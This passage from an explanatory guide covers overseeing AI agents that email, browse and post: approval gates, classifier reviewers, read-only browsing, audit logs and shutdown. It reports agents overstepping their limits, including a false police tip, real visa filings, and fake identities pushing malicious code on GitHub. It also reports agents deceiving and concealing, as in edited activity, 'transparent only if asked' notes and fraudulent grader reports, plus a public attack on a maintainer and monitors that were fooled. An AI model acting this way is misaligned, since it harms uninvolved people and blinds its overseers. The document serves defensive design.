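Now suppose a filter picks out the riskiest 40, which take 13 minutes to read. If they include 90% of the harmful drafts, and the fresher reviewer catches 90% of those, the gate stops 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.6 a day. The reviewer does a tenth of the work and stops more. In general,

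harmful drafts stopped = harmful drafts × share in the queue × share the reviewer catches

All of these numbers are assumptions, and changing them can reverse the result:

| Assumption | Stopped when reviewing all 400 | Stopped when reviewing the riskiest 40 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| The reviewer catches 90% either way | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| The reviewer catches 50% either way | 1.0 | 0.9 |
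| The 40 include only half of the harmful drafts | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| The reviewer catches 5% in the long queue and 17% in the short one, as in Anthropic's experiment | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The result depends on the assumption that a short queue makes the reviewer more attentive. Without that gain in attention, reading every draft would stop at least as many harmful ones, because the 40 selected drafts may not include them all. The filter also matters, but it can miss some harmful drafts. If the reviewer catches 50% of harmful drafts when reading everything and 90% of those in the short queue, the short queue stops more as long as it includes over 56% of the harmful drafts.

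Neither arrangement is much of a safeguard at the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment. Twenty seconds may also be too short. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took 33 seconds with the best screen, and at that pace reading all 400 would take 3.7 hours and reading the riskiest 40 would take 22 minutes.

### Programs that approve

Anthropic and OpenAI both use a second model for much of the approval work. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks riskier actions against what the user has authorized. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

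The classifier works in two stages. According to Anthropic's March figures, the first stage, a fast filter, on its own wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Adding the second stage, a slower check of the actions the filter flagged, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. With only 52 real cases, the full system's true miss rate on such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The full system also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

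In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It could make the same error with an office request, such as by taking "Sort things out with the accountant" as permission to send the accountant the whole payroll file.

By August the classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. The testers refused only six that it had allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. Anthropic also describes an incident in its own offices in which an agent's upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the user decided what to do next.

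OpenAI's equivalent for its coding agent, Codex, examines only actions that would leave the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company. Manual approval would have interrupted a user for 720 of them. The reviewer denied seven, and only three led the agent to stop and ask. In tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped. They warn that testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

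Auto mode did worse in an independent test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that when the test used 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, auto mode let most of the risky actions through. Many of these actions caused damage through file edits, which the classifier doesn't check.

If Anthropic's March rates applied to email, a classifier screening the 400 drafts would hold back, on average, about 1.7 of the two harmful ones and 1.6 harmless ones. A person could read those three or so drafts in about a minute, which is a far better use of a reviewer than either queue in the example above. But these rates come from coding. The classifier also doesn't receive what the agent's tools returned, because that text might contain planted instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier therefore can't always distinguish details the agent looked up from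 ones it made up, which is a serious gap for email. Such a classifier would have had trouble with the testimonials that AI Village's agents invented, and it couldn't check the March total.

Hossain and colleagues' monitor covers part of this gap by recording which files and messages each draft draws on. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of unsafe actions that went through fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. It could flag raw invoice rows in an attachment but couldn't check whether the agent had added them up correctly.

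Claude Code's auto mode lets an agent try another route after a refusal, and goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. This works well for code, where a safer route often exists. A refused email should instead go straight to a person, like one stopped by a DLP filter.

Automatic approval is spreading beyond code. Anthropic announced in October that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, and it is the default in Claude's browser side panel, according to Anthropic's help pages. Claude can now send Gmail replies, subject to approval settings. Kylon's *Claude can now send Gmail replies, while Cowork expands to paid plans* advises companies to start with drafts or explicit approval, and to count corrections, wrong recipients and duplicates before relaxing those controls.

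### What a gate costs, and who takes the blame

Critics object that approval gates remove much of the reason for having an agent. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) argues that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once agents work for hours or in parallel. In the example above, reading everything would take more than a quarter of someone's working day. Anthropic's February study also advises against rules that require a person to approve every action, because they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

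Requiring approval can also shift blame to someone who had little chance of preventing the harm. An approver who has already seen 300 drafts that day is formally responsible for the next one, and the company can cite their click as proof of approval. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, warns that such a control can fail without a compliance report showing it.

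Supporters reply that only some messages need approval, such as a first email to a stranger or a promise of money. These are rare enough for someone to read properly, and a mistake in one also harms the recipient, who saved no time by using the agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several studies in which agents with a person involved performed better than fully autonomous ones. But those people could steer the agent and add what it didn't know, which is a different job from spotting two bad drafts among 400. Despite his doubts, Neely recommends reading everything early in a deployment, because that is how a company learns what its agent does.

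The critics are right to object to permanent approval gates on every message. The evidence favors having a person review every message for the first few weeks, then only a short list of message types that no program may approve, with an automated check on the rest. Neely suggests much the same and adds that the second check should run on a different system.

He also asks how a company would know whether an approver had actually read what they approved. Using a method from Anthropic's experiment, the host can slip a harmful test draft into the queue about once a week, with sending blocked, and record whether the approver stops it. After a year the company would have about 50 results. If the approver had stopped only seven, the company would know that approval was stopping few harmful messages, and that the approver needed a shorter queue more than a reminder to pay attention.

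## Web posts, forms and comments

An agent with a browser can contact people through web forms, which an approval gate on its email tool doesn't cover. If it has an account on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, it can also write to anyone who runs a public project there. It can do both without a tool called "send". A web post also has no "to" field, so a recipient allowlist has no addresses to check.

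### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invented example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them. One of those pages, on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, described an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the police, which the model used to submit a tip at 11:27 p.m.

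ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the tip. The model wrote that it might have information about the case, recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, and asked the police to contact it. It had seen nobody, and the page gave no description of the killer. The model also left the name and contact fields empty, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), so the police could not have replied.

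The police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. Homicide investigators never received it. Officials did not explain why it was marked as spam, so it may have been stopped only by luck. Anthropic did not notice the tip for more than two months.

Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. The model seems to have followed all of these rules, and the ban on personal data may explain the empty name field. Anthropic believes that the model was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, which is plausible, but the police still received a false statement.

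A list of forbidden actions, like a denylist of email addresses, allows whatever its author forgot to include. A browser that could not submit forms would have prevented the tip, but also some harmless example tasks, such as searching a library catalog. For this test, the host could have recorded each form the model tried to submit and ended the task there. Anthropic would still have had its examples without anything being sent to anyone.

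### Visa applications from a failed practice run

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed the tip, also describes a wider category of behavior in which Claude submits sensitive forms on real websites. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

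Anthropic did not name the website, but The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026), reported that the agents had filled out visa applications on the State Department's site. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that the agents submitted 20 applications, one in May and 19 in August, and that the department had processed none of them when the submissions came to light.

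*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents filed incomplete visa applications after practice versions of the site failed to load. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, lists Haiku 4.5 and an unreleased research model in the category of sensitive forms, so the research model probably filed the visa forms.

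Clearer instructions might have prevented the police tip, since Haiku 4.5 had none about forms. They would probably have helped less with the visa applications, because that model was supposed to stop before submitting and did not. If the host had let the browser open only the practice site, the agent would have had no real form to fill in when that site failed, and the task would have ended.

After earlier incidents in security tests, Anthropic had already advised its testing partners in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) to confirm in advance that each challenge was solvable, because agents often look for another way when a target is offline. Here, checking that the practice site loads would take seconds.

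Anthropic says the cases in its October report had minimal real-world impact, but it has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's new tools blocked every case in the report when Anthropic tested them. That is encouraging, but a tool built after an incident should catch it, and the next incident may involve a different kind of form.

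### Invented people on GitHub

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing how well seven models could solve a security challenge on two simulated networks. It had given the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, some of them aimed at real people.

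Most of these actions were part of one sustained effort by an agent running Claude Mythos 5. The agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and then created several false identities to pressure one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. It also tried to send people messages and files through an online file-transfer service.

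The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant and not because a technical barrier prevented it. Those people had not agreed to take part in a test.

Some of the messages were for other agents. One agent left public notes on GitHub offering to collaborate with agents working on the same challenge, and explained how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found the notes and used the accounts. OpenAI agents have also used a German wiki as a message board.

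| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 21% of its runs, but that figure can't be applied to ordinary use. AISI chose permissive conditions to find out the most the models could do, and neither model is on sale in the configuration AISI tested. The runs also affected one another, because some agents used accounts that earlier ones had left behind. AISI could not determine when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or to what extent they thought the exercise was fictional.

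AISI attributes the behavior mainly to persistence. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not be solved within the rules. The faulty prompt is only part of the explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told them to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction. It had also judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and was slow to reconsider as models improved. AISI relied on general security monitoring, which detected unusual data transfers only afterwards.

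The cause most relevant to least privilege is internet access. An agent needs only permission to read from the web to download a tool. It needs permission to submit data before it can open an account or argue with a maintainer, and AISI's task required neither action. AISI is building finer network controls for these tests and says that evaluators should have to justify internet access each time. Open access is no longer its standard for such tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

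### An agent that attacked a maintainer by name

An agent can also do harm while being open about what it is. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project had reserved that task for human contributors. The agent then looked through Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post attacking him by name. It accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping and speculated that he felt threatened. The agent linked to the post in the GitHub discussion and later published an apology.

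Shambaugh described the episode on his blog. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator said they had not told the agent to attack Shambaugh and had not read the post before it appeared. They had given the agent its own accounts, encouraged it to blog, and supervised it very little. Outsiders have no good way to check all of this.

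If the account is accurate, the agent could publish without anyone's approval. Requiring approval for blog posts would have given the operator a chance to stop the attack, though an operator who wanted to see what the agent would do might have approved it anyway. Giving the agent no blog access would have been safer, since it only had to propose changes and answer questions about them to contribute code.

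Restricting the agent to approved websites would not have been enough, because it had good reason to use GitHub and could have posted the same attack there as a comment. Limiting it to one or two replies after a rejection would have let it correct a misunderstanding but made a campaign difficult. A content rule could also hold any public post that criticizes a named person.

### Reading without submitting

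The safest default for a browsing agent is to let it read pages and submit nothing. This is harder to enforce than it sounds.

A browser communicates with a website by sending requests, most of which use one of two methods. A GET request fetches content, such as a page or an image. A POST request sends data for the website to process, such as the contents of a form. A simple read-only rule allows GET requests and blocks both POST requests and a few rarer methods that change or delete things.

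Under web standards, a GET request should only retrieve information, but websites can ignore this. Many sites also use POST for requests that only read data.

| What the agent does | Usual method | Result | Was this the right result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a page about a homicide | GET | Allowed | Yes |
| Submits a tip through a form | POST | Blocked | Yes |
| Searches a catalog whose search box uses POST | POST | Blocked | No, the site would only have shown a list |
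| Copies a public project's code with Git, the usual tool for this | GET, then POST | Blocked | No, copying code reaches nobody |
| Opens a link that accepts an invitation | GET | Allowed | No, the organizer receives an answer |
| Types into a website's live chat | Often a connection that opens with GET | Often allowed | No, someone may be reading |

The office manager would have the same problem if a supplier's website asked for a customer number before showing invoices. The agent would have to submit the number to read the invoice, and the rule would block that.

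Exceptions can fix the most common errors. Git uses one web address for copying a project and another for uploading changes, so a rule can allow copying but not uploading. The manager could similarly approve the supplier's invoice page. Links that trigger an action when opened are harder to handle, because their addresses often look like those of ordinary links. ceLLMate, the research system that checks a browser's requests, depends on descriptions that most sites lack.

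A rule inside the browser also misses requests from other programs. If the agent can run code, it can submit a form without opening a browser. The check therefore belongs at a network gateway that handles all the agent's traffic. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the gateway has to decrypt it to tell reading from posting. Without decryption, it can usually see which site the agent is contacting, but it can only allow or block the whole site.

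As with ShadowLeak, a request that changes nothing can still carry private text out in the web address. Anthropic limits this risk by letting Claude's fetch tool open only addresses that the user supplied or that an earlier search or fetch returned (Willison, 2025). Willison (2026) reports that Ayush Paul found a hole in this design in July 2026. An agent that browses freely should therefore have as little private data as possible, even if it can't post.

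### Where an agent may post, and as whom

When a task requires posting, the host can list the places where the agent may write, just as an allowlist names the people it may email. Listing only "GitHub" would be too broad, because that covers every public project on the site. Each entry should name a project, a discussion and a kind of action.

On GitHub, an owner can enforce part of this with an access token that covers only chosen projects and has separate permissions for code and for issues. Those limits don't apply to a browser signed in to the owner's account, which can do whatever the owner can. The host should therefore give the agent a restricted posting tool and keep its browser signed out. Signing out would not have prevented the police tip, however, because that form didn't require an account.

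A separate posting account has the same advantages as a separate mailbox, and its profile should likewise identify the agent as an AI and name a contact. Shambaugh knew he was dealing with an agent, whereas the several invented people in AISI's test would have hidden that from the maintainer. But MJ Rathbun had its own account and still published the attack, so a separate account needs posting limits too.

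The agent should have one such account and no means of opening others. An instruction is a weak way to enforce this, and blocking every sign-up page is impractical because any website can have one. However, many sites send a confirmation code by email or text message before they activate an account, and a browsing agent that can't read either can't finish signing up. An assistant that both manages email and browses the web could complete sign-ups confirmed by email, so the host should either split the work between two agents or withhold confirmation messages from the assistant. Neither measure prevents sign-ups on sites that don't require confirmation.

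Public posts are also well suited to an approval gate. Most office agents publish far less than they email, so the queue should be short enough for someone to read properly. Deleting a bad post afterwards is a poor substitute because, on GitHub for example, people who follow a discussion receive new comments by email and keep those emails after the comment is deleted. The approval screen should show the finished text, the page where it will appear, the account it will come from and anyone it mentions. The reviewer needs to see the page because a comment that looks reasonable by itself may be inappropriate in context, such as beneath a bereaved family's appeal for witnesses.

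The following policy puts these controls together:

```
check(request, task):
    if request creates an account:                      BLOCK

    if request only reads:
        if the address came from the user
           or from an earlier search or page:           ALLOW
        else:                                           BLOCK

    if (page, action) is not in task.approved_posts:    BLOCK
    HOLD until a person approves the exact text
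```

This rule would have blocked the police tip and the visa applications, because nobody running either test had a reason to approve a real government form. It would also have blocked the invented identities in AISI's test. MJ Rathbun's operator could have approved code proposals to matplotlib but not blog posts. The line "if request only reads" is weak because the host will sometimes misclassify a request. When the host is unsure, it should treat the request as a post.

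Instructions are still worth writing, because an agent that knows the limits wastes less time on actions the host will refuse. Anthropic advises testers to state which targets and actions are in scope, and to phrase limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. In one of the summer's earlier incidents, testers told Claude that it had no internet access when it did. Anthropic thinks this may have led the model to doubt that the systems it found were real. An agent told that its browser can't submit forms could similarly mistake a working form for a fake one.

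### Invitations, document comments and link previews

Office software offers several ways to write to people that a list of an agent's tools might not make obvious.

| Channel | What reaches people | Narrower permission |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar event with guests | An invitation with the title and description, and perhaps a cancellation later | Create events without guests |
| Comment in a shared document | The comment, and often an email to anyone it names | Read the document, or write in a private copy |
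| Sharing a file | The file, and usually an email with a note | Open files but not change who can see them |
| Link in a chat message | A preview for readers, and a request to the linked website | Post without links, or with previews turned off |

Suppose the manager asks the agent to set aside an hour to check the accountant's figures. The agent creates an event called "Find accountant's mistakes" and adds the accountant as a guest, so Microsoft 365 automatically sends an invitation. The accountant now has the title in their inbox, even though the manager had asked for a private reminder and the agent never used an email tool. A calendar tool without a guest field would have prevented this. If the agent has to schedule real meetings, the host can check the guest list against the same allowlist it uses for email.

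Comments in shared documents have a less visible audience. An agent that comments on a budget may be answering one colleague, but everyone with access to the file can read the comment. Someone may also share the file with a client months later, with the comments still in it. The data-flow rule can cover current readers if the host treats everyone who can open the document as a recipient. It can't account for people who gain access later, so an agent that handles confidential material should return its remarks to the user instead of writing them in the document.

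A link preview can disclose information to a third party even when the message goes to the right recipient. When an agent posts a link in a chat, the chat service often visits the page to fetch a title and picture. The linked website then receives the full web address, even if no one clicks. If the address contains a customer's name or account number, the website's owner can read it. Slack lets a program turn previews off for each message. This should be the default for an agent's posts, since readers lose only the preview and can still open the link.

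GitHub has similar side effects. Mentioning a username in a comment can notify that person, and a note attached to a code change can appear in a public discussion if it cites the discussion's number. An agent that only saves code to a public project is therefore also publishing text, so the host should check the notes along with the code.

### What websites allow

A website's rules can be stricter than those set by the agent's owner. GitHub's terms forbid automated programs from registering accounts, but they permit a "machine account" that a person sets up and takes responsibility for. A machine account is similar to the separate posting account described above, and it gives the site someone to contact. In AISI's test, GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms and helped remove what the agents had left behind.

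English Wikipedia generally requires approval before a bot may edit, and it expects the bot to have its own account, separate from its operator's. Editors can ask for a trial, in which the bot makes a few edits for people to inspect. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned AI-written answers in December 2022. An agent may still read a site with such a ban, but it should not have permission to post answers there.

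A website's rules about agents rarely stop an agent's post from appearing, because the site often can't tell that an agent wrote it. The rules are more useful to the person choosing where an agent may post, who should read them before approving a site and also check the rules of the particular project or group. For example, GitHub lets agents contribute through a properly registered account, but the agent MJ Rathbun chose a task that the matplotlib project had reserved for people.

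## Logs, review after sending, and shutting an agent off

Some bad messages will get past every limit and every approver. The agent's owner then has to notice the mistake, find out who received what, and stop the agent before it sends more. An audit log makes all of this much easier. It records what the agent sent, to whom and on whose authority, and is kept where the agent can't change it.

### What an audit log needs to record

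Suppose the accountant replies that the March total looks $1,500 too low. The office manager wants to know whether the agent missed an invoice, added wrongly or followed something in a supplier's email. A useful log entry would look like this:

| Field | Entry for the March email | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model version | The invoice agent, with the exact version of its model | Which other messages may have the same fault |
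| Person it acted for | The office manager | Whose authority the agent used |
| Triggering instruction | "Email the accountant the total of the March invoices" | Whether the agent did what the manager asked |
| Material read beforehand | 11 invoices, each with an identifier | Whether it missed something or read something misleading |
| Proposed text | "The total of the March invoices is $16,900" | What the model wrote |
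| Final text | The same | Whether a person or program changed it |
| All recipients | The accountant, with no copies | Who needs a correction |
| Policy decision | Allowed, with the version of the sending policy | Which rule let the message through |
| Approver | The manager, after eight seconds | Whether anyone is likely to have read it |
| Delivery result | Accepted by the accountant's mail server | Whether the message arrived |

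The manager has 12 invoices for March, but the log entry lists only 11. The search missed one for $1,500, and the model added correctly. If the entry had listed all 12, the manager would have suspected the arithmetic instead, which needs a different fix.

The host needs to log both the recipients in the model's tool call and the recipients the mail service received, because a tool can add a hidden recipient after the call, as the postmark-mcp package did. If the host gives each task a number and puts it in a hidden header of the message, an investigator can match the two records.

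A log this detailed creates a privacy problem. If it holds a full copy of everything the agent read, it duplicates private messages and files, much like the plain-text copies that Instinct kept. The host can instead store an identifier and a hash for each internal file. The hash would reveal a later change to the file, but if the file is deleted, the log can't be used to recover what the agent saw. The host should keep full copies of web pages because they change often. The company also needs to decide who may read the log and when to delete old entries.

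### Why the agent's own account is not enough

If the manager asks the agent what it did, the answer will be new text from the same model, and it might be wrong. For example, Ash reported that it had dealt with a secret email that was still in its owner's online mailbox.

An agent's notes can be misleading too. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes notes that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote during training for its own later use. One was an instruction to "be transparent only if asked", and others were meant to conceal mistakes. If an agent relies on such notes after a long session, its report to the owner may leave out what the owner needs to know.

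Anthropic made a related mistake in July 2026, when it first explained three incidents in which Claude models had reached outside companies' systems during security tests. Claude had repeatedly written that those systems were simulated, and Anthropic took this as evidence that Claude believed it. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Claude Mythos 5 also gave inconsistent answers to follow-up questions, and admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its reply. An agent's explanation is still worth saving as a clue, but the log should separate it from facts the host recorded.

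The sent folder is a poor substitute for a log because an agent with Microsoft's Mail.ReadWrite permission can delete messages from it. The host or a gateway should write the log to a separate system that accepts new entries but no changes, and the agent should have no credentials for that system.

Hashes can also expose tampering. Each entry gets a code that depends on its own contents and on the code before it:

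code(n) = hash(entry n, code(n − 1))

If someone alters entry 40, its code no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every code, so the host should send the latest code to another system each day.

This method can't reveal a message that was never logged. To find such messages, the company can compare the log with the mail service's records every night. If the mail service lists 212 messages from the agent's account and the log has 210, two went out by a route that the host didn't record. The comparison is much easier when the agent has its own account.

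### What mail logs and agent traces leave out

Most companies already collect some of this information, spread over several systems.

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mail journaling | A copy of each message and its recipients | The task, what the agent read, who approved |
| Microsoft 365 audit log | Which account sent or opened a message, and when | The full text and the instruction |
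| Google Workspace logs | Senders, recipients, delivery, and outside apps' use of their scopes | What the user asked for and why the agent wrote |
| Agent traces | The model and tool calls of one task, in order | Usually the text, and often delivery |

Journaling sends a copy of every message to an archive. In Microsoft Exchange, each copy comes with a report that lists the recipients, including hidden ones and members of mailing lists. Exchange Online doesn't accept one of its own mailboxes as the archive, so the copies are stored outside the mail system that the agent uses. But a journal of the manager's mailbox shows the manager as the sender even when the agent wrote the message.

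The Microsoft 365 audit log can help identify the program involved, but it is less reliable for finding out what an agent read. According to Microsoft's documentation, if a mailbox generates more than 1,000 records of opened mail within 24 hours, the service stops recording that activity for the next 24 hours. Few people open that much mail in a day, but an agent searching through years of invoices could.

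OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for tracing AI agents. A trace connects every model call and tool call in a task, so it is the best of these records for seeing how a message came about. By default, it leaves out prompts and tool arguments because they can contain private data, so the manager might learn that the agent called the sending tool after two searches, but not what it sent or to whom. Developers can turn those fields on, and should add the approver and the delivery result themselves. Many developers also keep only a sample of traces to save storage, which is fine for measuring speed but could discard the trace the manager needs.

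### How long bad messages went unnoticed

The AISI incident is an example of a fast response. AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of an alert on July 28. However, the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25. Other cases took far longer to come to light:

| Case | When it happened | When the developer found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in AISI's test contact real people | From July 25, 2026 | July 28 | Three days |
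| Claude sends police a false tip | July 18, 2026 | September 28 | 72 days |
| An OpenAI model pays with a cryptocurrency wallet that testers had not given it | June 26, 2026 | September | At least 67 days |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems during a test | January 2026 | August | About seven months |

Nylas suggests capping an agent at 50 messages an hour and 200 a day. Under those caps, an agent could send 600 messages in the three days before an alert and another 50 in the hour after it. Detecting the problem a day sooner would prevent up to 200 messages, compared with up to 50 for stopping the agent as soon as the alert arrives.

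The general security monitoring that alerted AISI would probably miss a single short web form. Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. That could explain why nobody noticed the tip for ten weeks.

The Philadelphia police learned of the incident on October 7, according to ABC News, and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's report gives the date as October 8 and says the company shared the finding as soon as it completed its technical review, as Bot Mutiny notes. The nine or ten days of review matter less than the 72 days before them, but a short first notice would have let the police look for the tip while Anthropic investigated.

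OpenAI has had similar delays. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 incidents on the company's disclosure page by mid-October. Most took place in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. It has since extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic.

Recipients often notice a problem before the agent's owner does. Shane Mac learned about his agent's post from his head of product, and Rob Pike complained in public. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to search real conversations for signs in users' responses that a model has done something wrong. A company could search replies to its agents' messages in the same way, looking for ones like "I think you have the wrong person". This wouldn't work for the Philadelphia tip, because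 nobody could reply to it.

Bounced messages are another signal that is easy to monitor. A host that paused an agent whenever five of its last 20 messages bounced would probably have stopped AI Village's emails to invented addresses early, without having to judge the text.

### A search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's first search after the July incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and it found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

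Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to security. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and kept 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Claude read those in the second stage and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

People could not have done this, because reading 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each would take about 767,000 hours, or nearly 400 working years. Assuming a model's review costs 1 to 10 cents per transcript, the second stage would cost $92,000 to $920,000. Some of these transcripts cover more than ten hours of an agent's work, so the actual cost could be higher.

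The first version of the search shows that even a careful review misses incidents in records the reviewers were not given. Anthropic published the result of the wider search, which also looked for serious incidents, on September 9, almost three weeks before it found the police tip. Either the tip's transcript was not in the collection, or the reviewers did not consider it about as serious as breaking into a company's systems. Similarly, an office that searches its agent's mail only for leaked salaries will not find testimonials the agent invented.

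The reviewing model can also be misled. Anthropic found that newer monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the worst of the four incidents, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action, caught these behaviors reliably. Forlini reports that in October a model OpenAI used as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. The log should therefore also cover the reviewer's actions, and a second model or a person should recheck some of the messages the reviewer passed.

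Human reviewers have weaknesses too. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

An ordinary company can afford a full search. If its agents send 400 messages on each of 250 working days, they send 100,000 a year. At the same assumed prices, a model could read all of them for $1,000 to $10,000. The model should compare each message with the material the agent had read, because an invented endorsement can look reasonable by itself.

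### What a 5% sample can find

People can review a small part of the agent's sent mail instead of reading all of it, as brokerage firms may do with correspondence. How likely a random sample is to catch a mistake depends mostly on how often the agent repeats it.

If a reviewer reads a share s of all messages, chosen at random, and k of the messages are bad, the chance of reading at least one bad message is

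1 − (1 − s)^k

Suppose an agent has sent 20 similar bad messages and a reviewer reads a random 5% of everything it sent. The chance that the reviewer misses all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of seeing at least one is about 64%. If the agent has sent only one bad message, the chance of seeing it is 5%.

| Share reviewed | One bad message | Five | Twenty | Sixty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
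| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 95% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that the reviewer recognizes every bad message in the sample. If they recognize only half, a 5% sample works like a 2.5% one, and the chance of catching at least one of the 20 falls to about 40%.

Sampling works well for finding repeated faults, such as a template with the wrong phone number. If an agent sends 20 messages a day with that fault, a 5% sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them within three days. The reviewer needs to find only one, because they can then search the log for every other message with the same template and model version.

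Reviewing a random 5% of sent messages is a bad way to find a rare, serious mistake, such as one email with the salary file attached. Doubling the sample to 10% would double the reviewer's work and still miss that email nine times out of ten. The company should instead review every message of the riskier kinds, such as those with attachments sent to people outside the company, and use the random sample to find faults that nobody thought to look for.

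### Stopping an agent, in order

Suppose the manager learns at 10 a.m. that the agent has been sending customers another customer's balance. These steps should follow:

1. **Stop sending.** The manager or an administrator blocks all the agent's outgoing messages at the host or gateway and empties any queue of delayed mail. This has to cover chat, web forms, sub-agents and scheduled tasks. The switch must work without the agent's cooperation.
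2. **Revoke its tokens.** An administrator withdraws the agent's access to each service and signs it out of any browser session. Given Exchange's delay of up to two hours, an agent that someone tried to stop only by changing its permissions could send another 100 messages at 50 an hour.
3. **Find every recipient.** The mail service's records show who received each message, including hidden recipients and members of mailing lists. For a web post, the company also has to consider people who got it as a notification, and other agents that may have acted on it, as in AISI's test.
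4. **Correct and notify.** A person, not the agent, tells recipients what was wrong and asks them to delete anything private. The customer whose balance leaked needs to hear about it too. In the EU and the UK, a company that discovers a breach of personal data generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.
5. **Preserve the records.** The company keeps the logs, the agent's memory and the exact versions of its model, instructions and sending policy.

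Preserving records comes last because it takes the longest, but an earlier step can easily destroy them. Administrators should disable the agent's account instead of deleting it, and isolate its machine without wiping it. If a harmful post is still online, they should save a copy before taking it down.

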